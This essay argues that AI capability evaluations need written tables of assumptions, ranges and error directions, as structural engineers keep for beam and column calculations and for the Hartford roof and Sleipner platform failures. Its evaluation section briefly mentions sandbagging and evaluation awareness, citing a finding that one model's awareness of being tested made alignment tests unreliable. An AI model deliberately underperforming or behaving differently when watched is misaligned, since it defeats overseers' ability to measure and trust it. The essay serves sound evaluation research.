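# Listing and checking the assumptions behind AI evaluations, as structural engineers do for simplified models

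## What a simplified model assumes, and what an AI evaluation assumes

Structural engineers work out whether buildings, bridges and other structures will stand up. They can rarely load a finished structure until it breaks, so they calculate its behaviour with a simplified model, which leaves out known features of the structure to make the calculation possible. The answer holds only under certain conditions, which engineers write down and check.

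AI developers and government institutes have a similar difficulty. Before the release of a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time), they want to know whether it could help someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. They cannot find out by letting it happen, so they run evaluations, which are tests whose results support claims about what a system can or will do. These claims also hold only under certain conditions, most of which the tests do not measure. Should an evaluation then carry a written list of its assumptions, with a range for each, as a structural calculation does?

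### A shelf of books

To find out whether a plank on two brackets will hold a row of books, an engineer models it as a straight bar of uniform wood, resting on two points under an evenly spread weight. The model leaves out the knots in the wood, the screws, the crumbling plaster behind the brackets, and the one large atlas at the left end.

Such calculations often use five terms. Load is the force that acts on a structure from outside, here mostly the weight of the books. Stress is the force inside the material per unit of area. Strain is the change in length under load, as a fraction of the original length. Stiffness is the stress needed to produce a given strain. Yield is the point at which a material such as steel stops springing back fully.

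Up to a point, stress and strain rise in proportion:

σ = E ε

Here σ is the stress, ε the strain and E the stiffness, or Young's modulus. For steel, E is about 200 gigapascals, so a stress of 100 megapascals stretches a one-metre bar by about half a millimetre. The equation is Hooke's law, and engineers treat it as an approximation. Cuevas-Badallo (2005), in *A Model-based Approach to Technological Theories*, found this openly acknowledged in textbooks on the strength of materials published between 1930 and 1981. Steel follows the law closely over a wide range of stress. Where a material departs from it noticeably, engineers use an experimental curve instead.

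The same textbooks contain statements that their authors know to be false. They treat materials as homogeneous and continuous, with no gaps between atoms, and usually as having the same properties in every direction, which is untrue of wood. The justification is that structures are far larger than atoms or crystals, so the fine detail hardly matters. That justification fails for a part only a few crystals thick. Theoretical mechanics, as Cuevas-Badallo points out, instead treats bodies as perfectly rigid. This false description works well for predicting how a plank falls but is useless for predicting how it sags.

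An assumption is a condition that must hold for a conclusion to follow from a calculation or a test result. For the shelf calculation, the condition is that the wood's unevenness is too slight to change the answer, not that the wood is uniform. Under the definitions in NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), whoever simplifies a system also assumes that the simplification makes no significant difference to the intended use.

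Each assumption has a range of validity, meaning the conditions under which it holds closely enough for the stated purpose. NASA distinguishes the widest region in which a model produces results from the usually smaller region in which those results agree acceptably with reality or some other trusted reference. Outside the smaller region but within the larger one, the model's results look like any others. NASA lets its analysts use the model there, but they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the result.

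A wrong assumption is an unsafe error if it makes a structure or an AI system look safer than it is, and a conservative error if it makes it look less safe. Wood under constant weight keeps sagging for years, so an engineer who leaves this out makes an unsafe error. Leaving out a back panel that helps hold the plank up is a conservative error. Engineers also apply a safety factor, the minimum ratio of calculated strength to expected load. With a factor of two, a shelf calculated to fail at 80 kilograms gets no more than 40 kilograms of books.

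### How evaluators test a frontier system

An AI evaluation starts from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm with an AI system and by what steps. Evaluators cannot responsibly test the harm itself, so they choose proxy tasks, which are safe, testable stand-ins for a dangerous or unmeasurable task. They try to get the system to do these tasks, and success triggers some action, such as holding back the release. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this workflow and identifies its assumption that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

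The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests hacking ability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule. The benchmark has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks. The institute also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, and it completed all the steps in two of them. The model did not complete a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

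Developers then compare results like these with a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous abilities, sets levels such as High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on a family of three models released in July, treats them all as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement, and bases the safeguards on those levels. In September, OpenAI (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

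Deciding from test results whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, Anthropic ran several evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1, some with human participants and some automated, and concluded that the model did not reach this threshold. One recent automated test for the same threshold, introduced with an earlier Claude model, was an exercise in designing RNA sequences, and drawing a conclusion about weapons from it requires a large inference.

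### From a score to a claim about risk

Evaluators cover that ground in steps:

score → ability on the tested tasks → ability on the real task → risk in the world

At every arrow something has to be true that the test itself did not measure.

A score can misstate a model's ability even on the tasks tested. The testing company Vals AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a setting that passed refused questions to another Anthropic model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with this setting, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals were counted as failures. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts questions it refused as questions it couldn't answer.

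The grader may also check too little. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) describes one that checks whether a script runs but ignores the state it leaves the computer in. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five widely used set-ups for testing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and found no quantifiable assessment of the grading step. A reported score of 82% on one of them therefore does not establish 82% of the ability being tested. Chance also affects scores. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a network of government AI institutes, calculates that 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for similar questions.

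A score can be too high because the system saw the answers in training. It can also be too low, which is the unsafe error when the score supports a safety claim. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The system may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. A related problem is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

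Researchers who study measurement discuss much of this under the name construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability has adopted a theory of what it means to be capable, usually without stating it.

The next assumption is that results on the tested tasks carry over to the real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests in controlled settings often overestimate practical usefulness. In one study it cites, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed significant human work on documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project. Such an overestimate is a problem for a company selling the agent, but for an evaluator worried about misuse it is a conservative error, provided that would-be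 attackers run into similar trouble. The report also notes that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system *cannot* do something. Differences between the test and the real world can therefore lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate what a system can do. The direction of the error matters for safety, so it is not enough to admit that the differences exist.

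Even ability on the real task does not establish risk. A system that has managed a task once in a test may seldom try it in use, may fail most of the time, or may run in a setting where success does no damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a demonstration of ability settles little about any of these possibilities. Risk also depends on the potential targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but it recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. How reassuring that is depends on how many hospitals and water companies have hardened their systems, which no test of Astra can measure.

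*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses a hypothetical example from law to show that good evidence for each step need not add up to good evidence for the whole. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the materials. Separately, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool, but the tool also overlooks a controlling precedent on 20% of requests. Both findings are still true, yet a fifth of the final memos are wrong, because the benchmark never tested searching and the lawyers checked only for invented citations. Reynolds suggests comparing adjoining studies on the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period.

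Studies can match on all five and still mislead in combination. Suppose a benchmark score predicts how often a system's drafts contain defects, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects in drafts from all the systems together. If the best-scoring systems mostly err by omission, which reviewers tend to miss, while the weak ones invent citations that any reviewer would catch, then 90% overstates what review achieves for the best systems. Write B for the benchmark score, D for the state of the draft and Z for the state of the reviewed memo:

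P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft states d

The review study measured P(Z | D), but the formula requires P(Z | D, B). An evaluator can safely substitute the first for the second if, once the state of the draft is known, the score adds no information about how review will turn out. This is an additional assumption that neither study makes.

### Limitation, assumption, range

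Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a simulated break-in, and the evaluator concludes that the model could not carry out such an attack. The evaluator adds in the report that the simulation is simpler than real networks and that more work is needed. This stated limitation is true, but it would be true of nearly any evaluation, so a reader cannot tell from it whether to doubt the conclusion.

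An assumption is more specific, and someone can check it. Here, the conclusion depends on an attacker not succeeding simply by trying more often. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts with it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The ten failures therefore support the conclusion for an attacker who gets a handful of attempts, but not for one who gets hundreds. Stating how many attempts the evidence covers gives the range within which the conclusion is supported.

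Official guidance varies in which of these it asks for. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to report caveats, limitations, statistical uncertainty and the contexts of use to which a result applies. Those contexts come close to a range for the result as a whole, but not for each condition behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that reports should document the "assumptions used to relate observed behavior to safety-relevant risk". NASA is stricter with its own modellers, who must record their assumptions, the reasons for them and their consequences, and must warn decision makers when a use violates an assumption.

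An assumption list for an AI evaluation would be a written table giving each assumption, its evidence, the range it covers, the direction of error if it fails, and the sign that would show failure. The list could stand alone or form part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to list and justify their assumptions. The evaluator partly controls how demanding the list is. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a trade-off in which more general conclusions need stronger conditions and more evidence, so an evaluator who cannot support an assumption over a wide range can still make a narrower claim.

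## How a beam calculation states and checks its assumptions

The strength-of-materials textbooks that Cuevas-Badallo studied teach engineering students the assumptions before any calculations. They begin by defining the subject and explaining its use, then set out how the theory simplifies the material, the shape and the load.

Assuming that a material is continuous makes it possible to apply calculus to it. A large body made of crystals can be assumed to have the same properties in every direction, because the crystals lie at random angles and their differences average out. The textbooks reduce real shapes to beams, plates, vaults and solid blocks. Loads may act throughout a body, as its weight does, or only on its surface, at one point or along a length. They may also act steadily or suddenly. A load counts as static if it builds up so gradually that accelerations hardly matter, as when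 someone places books on a shelf rather than dropping them.

Later chapters qualify some of these assumptions. In discussing brittle materials, the authors question whether any material is homogeneous. They add tables for the holes and cuts that designers need to join parts, and test results for fatigue, the weakening of a material under repeated loading. Where they don't know a material's behaviour accurately, they give safe maximum and minimum values. Cuevas-Badallo traces these habits to the purpose of the subject, since engineers try to avoid surprises in a finished structure, while scientists may prize a theory that predicts something surprising.

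For beams, engineers can go further than such general statements, because they can put a number on most of the assumptions.

### Four assumptions about bending

A beam is a long, thin member that carries load across its length, like the plank of a shelf. Galileo remarked in 1638 that a rod that can bear a great weight lengthwise breaks easily under a much smaller weight laid across it. There was no theory of bending until the middle of the 18th century. *A New Framework for Unidimensional Structures Based on Generalised Continua* (2025) recounts that Daniel Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler then related the stresses inside a beam to its curvature. Engineers still use their theory every day.

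*Beam theory*, a chapter of an online mechanics textbook, defines the Euler–Bernoulli beam by four assumptions:

- The deformations are small.
- The material is linearly elastic, so that stress is proportional to strain.
- Poisson effects are negligible. (A bar that stretches lengthwise also gets slightly thinner. Poisson's ratio, ν, compares the two strains and is about 0.3 for steel.)
- Every cross section stays plane, and stays perpendicular to the axis of the beam.

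Gently bending a rubber eraser with upright lines drawn on its side illustrates the condition on cross sections. The lines tilt but stay straight and at right angles to the curved long edge. Most of the simplification comes from this assumption. A full calculation solves for three components of movement at every point of a solid body, usually by computer, whereas an Euler–Bernoulli calculation solves for one curve.

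### Where each assumption enters

Let x run along the beam and y upward from the neutral axis, the line inside the beam that keeps its length when the beam bends. The deflection w is how far this axis moves up or down. A prime marks a rate of change along the beam, so w′ is the slope and w″ is the rate at which the slope changes.

Suppose bending tilts the axis by an angle θ at some point. The cross section stays perpendicular to the axis, so it also tilts by θ, and a particle at height y moves back along the beam by y sin θ. If the cross section could tilt independently, its angle would be a second unknown.

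Small deformations allow the engineer to replace sin θ with the slope w′. Beams in service seldom have slopes much above 0.01, and there the replacement changes the answer by less than one part in ten thousand. The lengthwise movement u of the particle is then

u = −y w′

and the strain, which is the rate at which u changes along the beam, is

ε = −y w″

In a sagging beam, the material above the axis therefore shortens and the material below it stretches, in proportion to the distance from the axis. The formula uses w″ for the curvature of the beam, although the exact curvature κ is

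κ = w″ / (1 + w′²)^(3/2)

Dropping the denominator also relies on the assumption that deformations are small. *Beam Deflection Assumptions*, a teaching page from Missouri University of Science and Technology, gives the resulting error as about 1.5% for a slope of 0.1. That slope is a rise of ten centimetres per metre, which is already steep for a beam.

Linear elasticity and the neglect of Poisson effects turn strain into stress:

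σ = E ε = −E y w″

This step contradicts the geometry above, which implies that the cross sections keep their exact size. If they did, the steel could not get thinner as it stretched, and its stiffness would be about 35% higher than E. But nothing presses on the sides of a real beam, so the steel is free to contract. Engineers therefore set the sideways stresses to zero and use plain Hooke's law. The contradiction hardly affects the bending of a beam about as wide as it is deep. A wide steel plate is stiffer than the formula predicts by a factor of 1/(1 − ν²), or about 10%, because the material in the middle can't contract freely across the width.

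The stresses on a cross section pull on one side of the axis and push on the other, and together they resist the turning effect of the load, which engineers call the bending moment, M. Adding up the force on each strip of area dA times its distance from the axis gives

M = E w″ ∫ y² dA = E I w″

The integral I, the second moment of area, depends only on the shape of the cross section. For a rectangle of width b and depth h it is bh³/12, so a beam twice as deep is eight times as stiff. E could come outside the integral only because the stiffness is the same all over the section, which is the homogeneous material of the textbooks. Combining the last two results removes w″:

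σ = −M y / I

Engineers usually leave out the sign and call this My/I. The stress is greatest at the top and bottom surfaces.

The load enters through the balance of forces on a short slice of the beam. Let q be the load per unit of length, counted as positive upward, and T the shear force, the vertical force that neighbouring parts of the beam exert on each other. Balance requires T to change along the beam at the rate q, and M to change at the rate T. With a constant section, this gives the deflection equation:

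E I d⁴w/dx⁴ = q

This balance also assumes small deformations, because it treats the beam as if it were still straight. It ignores the extra moment that arises when a force compresses a slightly bent beam from its ends, so the equation cannot predict buckling, as Open Educational Resources' *Plane Beam Approximations* points out.

To solve the equation, the engineer must also say how the supports hold the beam. If both ends rest on supports and can turn freely, w and M are zero there, and a load P at the centre of a span L produces a midpoint deflection of

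δ = P L³ / (48 E I)

The calculation also assumes that the ends can turn freely, which is not among the four assumptions but greatly affects the results. If both ends were built rigidly into walls, the deflection would be a quarter as large and the greatest bending moment half as large. If an engineer assumes rigid walls but the ends turn freely, the actual stress will be twice the calculated stress.

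### Measuring the error with a richer theory

The assumption that cross sections stay perpendicular to the beam's axis leads to a second contradiction. It rules out shear, the sliding deformation seen in a pack of cards when the top is pushed sideways. Without shear there is no shear stress, and so no shear force, but the balance of forces requires a shear force wherever the bending moment varies along the beam.

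Stephen Timoshenko and Paul Ehrenfest removed this contradiction in the early 20th century. In their theory, cross sections stay plane but may tilt away from the perpendicular. The extra angle is

γ = T / (k A G)

where A is the area of the section and G the shear modulus, the material's stiffness against shear. The factor k is a patch. In a rectangular beam the shear stress is zero at the top and bottom and peaks in the middle at one and a half times its average, but cross sections that stay plane allow only a uniform shear stress. Choosing k so that both distributions store the same energy gives 5/6. G. R. Cowper derived 0.85 for steel in 1966 from the three-dimensional equations of elasticity, and published values for rectangles range from 0.822 to 0.870.

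The theory yields an estimate of what the simpler one leaves out. Under a central load each support carries P/2, so the shear force is P/2 throughout each half of the beam. The extra angle over half a span adds a deflection of

δ_shear = P L / (4 k A G)

Dividing by the bending deflection gives the shear correction for a rectangular beam:

δ_shear / δ = 12 E I / (k A G L²) = (E/G) (1/k) (h/L)²

For steel, E/G is about 2.6, so with k = 5/6 the correction is 3.12 (h/L)². Halving the span quadruples the correction. The disagreement about k matters little, because the published values all give a coefficient between 2.99 and 3.16.

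Engineers commonly estimate the error from an assumption by solving the same problem with a theory that makes the assumption and one that doesn't, then treating the difference as the error. InformIT's textbook chapter *Bending of Beams* uses the full theory of elasticity in this way to set limits on the elementary theory. But the comparison measures only the error from assumptions that the fuller theory drops. Timoshenko and Ehrenfest still assumed that cross sections stay plane, so their theory can't show how sections warp near a load, a support or a hole. By Saint-Venant's principle, which Cuevas-Badallo's textbooks state along with Hooke's law, such disturbances die out with distance. In a beam, they fade within about one depth of the section.

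The shear-corrected theory needs checking too. *Analysis of Deep to Moderately Deep Beams Using Timoshenko Theory* (2025) compared both theories with a two-dimensional finite element calculation, in which a computer divides the beam into many small pieces and solves for all of them together. The test case was a cantilever, a beam clamped at one end and loaded at the other. For a cantilever 1.5 times as long as it is deep, the simple formula gave a deflection of 13.5 in the study's units, the shear-corrected formula 18.18 and the finite elements 17.92. The simple formula was about 25% below the finite element result, and the corrected one was 1.5% above it. A centrally loaded beam on two supports bends like two such cantilevers placed back to back, so these figures also apply to a beam with a span of three times its depth, except for local effects under the load.

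*Topology Optimization of Graded Truss Lattices Based on On-the-Fly Homogenization* (2022) reports a similar check, made before choosing a theory for designing lattices of tiny struts. For a cantilever half as deep as it was long, the simple theory was off by roughly 27% in the stored energy. The Timoshenko–Ehrenfest theory stayed within 5% even when the depth equalled the length. The researchers were willing to accept a 5% error, so they used the Timoshenko–Ehrenfest theory for the rest of their work.

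Mathematicians have asked for more than agreement in particular cases. *A Justification of the Timoshenko Beam Model through Γ-Convergence* (2015) argues that experimental confirmation is important but cannot replace a proof that a model approximates its accepted "parent theory", here three-dimensional elasticity. Engineers had used Timoshenko's beam theory for most of a century before the paper gave the first such proof by Γ-convergence, a technique for showing that the solutions of one problem approach those of a simpler one. The proof describes what happens as a beam becomes ever thinner, so a designer still needs to estimate the error at a beam's actual depth.

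Many engineers rely on a limit for the ratio of length to depth. *Beam Deflection Assumptions* says that above a ratio of ten, shear contributes less than 2 to 3% of the deformation. *Analysis of Deep to Moderately Deep Beams Using Timoshenko Theory* also reserves the simple theory for ratios of about ten or more, and recommends a two- or three-dimensional calculation below two. These limits are convenient, but they leave out the effect of the supports. At a ratio of ten, the shear correction under a point load is about 0.8% for a cantilever, 3% for a beam on two supports with a central load, and 12% for the same beam with both ends rigidly fixed.

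Some limits determine which design requirements apply, rather than where a formula is accurate. FIN EC's *Member types*, a help page for structural design software, cites a rule from the European concrete standard that classes a member as a beam if its span is at least three times its depth. Meeting this limit does not make the simple deflection formula accurate. At a ratio of three, a steel beam on two supports has a shear correction of about 35%.

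### A steel beam at three spans

For example, a solid steel bar, 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep, rests on two supports 3 m apart and carries a load at its centre. The steel has a stiffness E of 210 GPa and yields at 250 MPa. The bar's second moment of area, I, is 100⁴/12, or about 8.33 million mm⁴.

The greatest bending moment, PL/4, occurs under the load. The bending stress at the surface, My/I, reaches 250 MPa at a load of 55.6 kN, roughly the weight of 5.7 tonnes. At that load the formula gives a deflection of about 18 mm and a slope at the ends of PL²/(16EI), or 0.018. The error in the curvature is then about 0.05%, and the shear correction is 0.35%.

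As the load on this beam grows, the assumption of linear elasticity therefore fails long before the slopes become too large for the calculation. The shear correction depends only on the beam's material and proportions, not on the load, so an engineer has to check it when choosing the dimensions.

The same calculation for shorter spans gives these results:

| Span | Span ÷ depth | Load at first yield | Deflection at that load, simple formula | End slope | Shear correction |
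|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 30 | 55.6 kN | 17.9 mm | 0.018 | 0.35% |
| 1 m | 10 | 167 kN | 2.0 mm | 0.006 | 3.1% |
| 0.3 m | 3 | 556 kN | 0.18 mm | 0.002 | 35% |

At 1 m the simple theory is still accurate enough for most purposes. At 0.3 m it underestimates the true deflection by about a quarter. That error is only about 0.06 mm, which is too small to matter for a beam across a ditch, but whether it matters elsewhere depends on what the engineer wants to know.

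Laboratories also use the beam deflection formula to find a material's stiffness, E. They load a bar at its centre, measure the deflection and solve for E, as a set of teaching notes describes (MIT, 2000). On a bar only three times as long as it is deep, part of the measured deflection comes from shear, so a tester who attributes all of it to bending will report a stiffness about a quarter too low.

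The calculated stress is also less reliable in the short beam. The shear correction does not show this, because the Timoshenko–Ehrenfest theory leads to the same stress formula, My/I. But if each support disturbs about 100 mm of the beam, and the load another 100 mm on either side, the disturbed zones cover the entire 300 mm. No part of the beam is then far enough from a load or support for the formula to be reliable, so the engineer needs a finite element calculation. In the 3 m beam, the same zones cover about an eighth of the length, although one of them is directly under the load, where the bending stress is greatest.

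### The list for the 3 m beam

Suppose the engineer wants to predict the load at first yield and the deflection to within about 5%. The engineer lists the four assumptions of the theory and several specific to this beam, including that its weight can be ignored. The beam weighs about 2.3 kN, which uses up about 2% of the bending moment it can take before it yields and so lowers the load at first yield from 55.6 to 54.4 kN. The error from ignoring the weight is small but unsafe, and an engineer who listed only the theory's assumptions would have missed it.

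In the table, "unsafe" means the real beam would deflect more, or yield sooner, than the calculation predicts. The evidence from tests and inspections is the kind an engineer would typically obtain.

| Assumption | Evidence | Range | Error if it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformations are small | End slope of 0.018 at first yield | Slopes up to 0.1, where the curvature error is 1.5% | Either direction, depending on the supports; unsafe if a force also squeezes the beam from its ends | End slope above 0.1 |
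| Steel is linearly elastic | Supplier's tensile test | Stress below 250 MPa, or a central load up to 54.4 kN with the beam's own weight | Unsafe for deflection | Beam stays bent after unloading |
| Poisson effects are negligible | Section as wide as it is deep, with free sides | Narrow sections; a wide plate is about 10% stiffer | Conservative for deflection | Deflection slightly below the calculated value |
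| Cross sections stay plane and perpendicular | Shear correction of 0.35%; finite element check of the correction formula | Spans of at least ten depths, where the correction is 3%; stresses more than 100 mm from load and supports | Unsafe for deflection; local stresses uncertain | Deflection above the calculated value while the steel is still elastic |
| Steel is uniform, without holes or cuts | Inspection of the bar | Whole length of the beam | Unsafe, since stress concentrates around a hole | Cracks or permanent dents near a flaw |
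| Ends turn freely | Inspection of the supports | Supports without clamps or welds | Conservative for deflection and for stress at the centre | Ends stay level under load |
| Load is central and static, and the beam's weight is negligible | Weight of 2.3 kN, about 2% of the moment at yield | Slowly applied loads; spans near 3 m or shorter | Unsafe if the load is sudden or the span much longer | Vibration, or visible sag before loading |

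## What happens when a structural model is used outside its range

The beam table was for a steel bar lying across two supports. If the same bar stands upright and carries a load on its top, it becomes a column, and the engineer needs a different calculation. There are two simple ones. Each works well for some columns and badly for others, and its bad answers look as reasonable on paper as its good ones.

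### The same bar as a column

The crushing calculation multiplies the area of the cross section, A, by the stress at which the steel yields, σ_y:

P_c = A σ_y = 10,000 mm² × 250 MPa = 2,500 kN

This formula does not include length, so it gives 2,500 kN for both a ten-centimetre block and a ten-metre pole. But a long, thin member bows sideways and gives way well before its material crushes, much as a plastic ruler bows when you press down on its end. Engineers call this buckling.

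Euler worked out the buckling load in 1744. Suppose both ends of the column are pinned, meaning that they stay in place but can turn, and that the column already bows sideways by a small distance w. The load P then acts off the column's axis and produces a bending moment of −Pw. Putting this into the beam equation M = E I w″ gives

E I w″ = −P w

A perfectly straight column satisfies this equation at any load. A bowed one can satisfy it only in the shape of a sine wave that starts and ends at the pins. The lowest load that allows this belongs to a single half-wave:

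P_E = π² E I / L²

A column nudged sideways springs back if it carries less than the critical load, but above that load even the slightest bow grows. The size of the bow cancels out of the equation, so the theory predicts the load at which buckling starts but not how far the column will bend.

For the 3 m bar, Euler's formula gives about 1,920 kN. The crushing calculation gives a load 30% higher, which is unsafe. At 1.5 m, Euler's formula is the unsafe one, because halving the length quadruples its result to about 7,680 kN, three times what the material can bear. The formula assumes the steel stays elastic, but that load would mean a stress of 768 MPa in steel that yields at 250 MPa.

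To find where the two formulas cross, engineers use the radius of gyration, r = √(I/A), which measures how far the material lies from the axis. For this bar it is 28.9 mm. The ratio L/r is the slenderness of the column. Dividing Euler's load by the area gives a stress of π²E/(L/r)², which equals the yield stress when

L/r = π √(E/σ_y) = π √(210,000/250) ≈ 91

This bar reaches that slenderness at a length of 2.63 m. Euler's formula applies to columns well above this slenderness, and the crushing calculation applies to columns well below it.

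Real columns carry less than either value because they are never quite straight. If a column starts with a bow e, the load increases the bow to e/(1 − P/P_E), and the extra bending adds to the compression on the inside of the curve. With c as half the depth of the bar, the greatest stress is

σ = P/A + P e c / [I (1 − P/P_E)]

The last column of this table gives the load at which the steel first yields if the initial bow is a thousandth of the length, or 3 mm for the 3 m bar.

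| Length | Slenderness | Crushing | Euler | First yield with a slight bow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 52 | 2,500 kN | 7,680 kN | 2,220 kN |
| 2.63 m | 91 | 2,500 kN | 2,500 kN | 1,690 kN |
| 3 m | 104 | 2,500 kN | 1,920 kN | 1,450 kN |
| 4 m | 139 | 2,500 kN | 1,080 kN | 930 kN |

At 2.63 m the two formulas give the same strength, which is nearly 50% too high. Their agreement isn't evidence that they are accurate, because both leave out the bow. Off-centre loads, and stresses left in the steel after it cooled, lower the real strength further.

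### Unsafe and conservative errors

Both formulas overestimate a column's strength when an engineer uses them outside their range. Other mistakes, such as misjudging how the column's ends are held, can lead to either an overestimate or an underestimate. A column with both ends built rigidly into the structure buckles as though it were a pinned column half as long, so its Euler load is four times as high. An engineer who wrongly assumes pinned ends wastes some steel, but one who wrongly assumes rigid ends may overestimate a slender column's strength by a factor of four.

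Whether an error is on the safe side also depends on what is being calculated. Overestimating the weight of a roof is conservative for the columns that hold it up, but unsafe for the bolts that hold it down in a storm. So an engineer has to check for each calculation whether the assumption is conservative.

### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a space frame, a three-dimensional grid of steel bars, that measured about 110 by 91 m and rested on four pylons. It collapsed under heavy snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after about 5,000 people had left a basketball game there. Nobody was hurt. Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, drew on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates, the engineers the city's panel hired to investigate.

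The bars in the top layer were 9.14 m long and in compression. The designers assumed that braces held them at their midpoints, which would leave an unbraced length of 4.57 m. Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* calls this assumption the key problem. The diagonal braces lay in the same sloping plane as the outer bars, so they stopped the bars from moving within that plane but not out of it. The outer bars could therefore buckle over their full length. By Euler's formula, doubling the unbraced length cuts the buckling load to a quarter.

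The investigators found that the outer top bars on the east and west sides were overloaded by 852%, those on the north and south sides by 213%, and the inner bars running east to west by 72%. The missing braces alone cannot explain the 852% overload, because a bar that was just adequate would be overloaded by only 300% if its strength were cut to a quarter. The bars also had a cross-shaped section that resists buckling poorly. Posts carrying the roof panels rested on the midpoints of some bars and bent them, and the frame weighed about 28% more than the designers had estimated. On the night of the collapse, the roof held only about half the load it should have been able to carry.

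The designers had checked the roof with software that was advanced for its time, but their computer model included only the main bars and applied the roof load only where those bars met. According to the investigators, adding the intermediate braces and the loads at the bars' midpoints would have revealed both the instability and the bending.

While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors reported excessive deflections at some joints. After the contractors lifted it into place, it deflected twice as much as calculated. The engineers replied that such discrepancies were to be expected. They might have asked what could cause one that large. In a linear model, deflection is proportional to load, so the frame's extra weight would explain a deflection only 28% above the calculated value, not 100%.

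Later signs got the same response. The frame had sagged so much that a subcontractor could not fit the outside panels, and the project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for delays. A photograph taken during construction shows two bowed bars. A citizen complained about the sagging roof the year after the building opened, but the complaint had no effect because the engineers and the contractor assured the city that all was well. The city had also not required its usual outside review for projects of this size.

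Investigators disagreed about how the collapse began. Another firm, Loomis and Loomis, also blamed gross design errors but thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed sideways. A consultant to the architect's insurer blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard, and the designers disputed the Zetlin findings. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the cause. Whichever theory is right, the deflection measured five years before the collapse showed that the roof was not behaving like the model.

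### The Sleipner platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 m high. On 23 August 1991 its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. A wall cracked, water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within about 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

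The base consisted of 24 large cells with small triangular gaps between them, called tricells. These were open to the sea at the top, so they filled with water that pressed outward on their walls. The designers calculated the forces with a finite element model and assumed that its elements around the tricells were fine and regular enough to give accurate shear forces. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the company developing the field, investigated and found that the calculated shear forces were only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed.

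The designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. They used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much compression helps concrete resist shear. Collins and his co-authors report that the formula predicted failure under 120 m of water. The wall failed at about 65 m. It had to last until 105 m to meet a safety factor of 1.5, so it would have passed under the formula even though it could not survive the lowering. Statoil likewise concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound design, because the joint needed a separate detailed analysis.

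The shear force itself was easy to find by hand. A wall of span s under an even pressure p passes half of the load to each end, so for each metre of height the shear force there is

V = p s / 2

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers who use simulation software, analyses a simplified tricell with a 5 m wall. Under one unit of pressure, the shear force is exactly 2.5 units. Calculating the force by adding up stresses from a finite element model gave the wrong sign on one side of the critical section when the mesh was coarse. Even with the finest mesh, the answers differed by about 20% of the true value, depending on where the engineer took the stresses.

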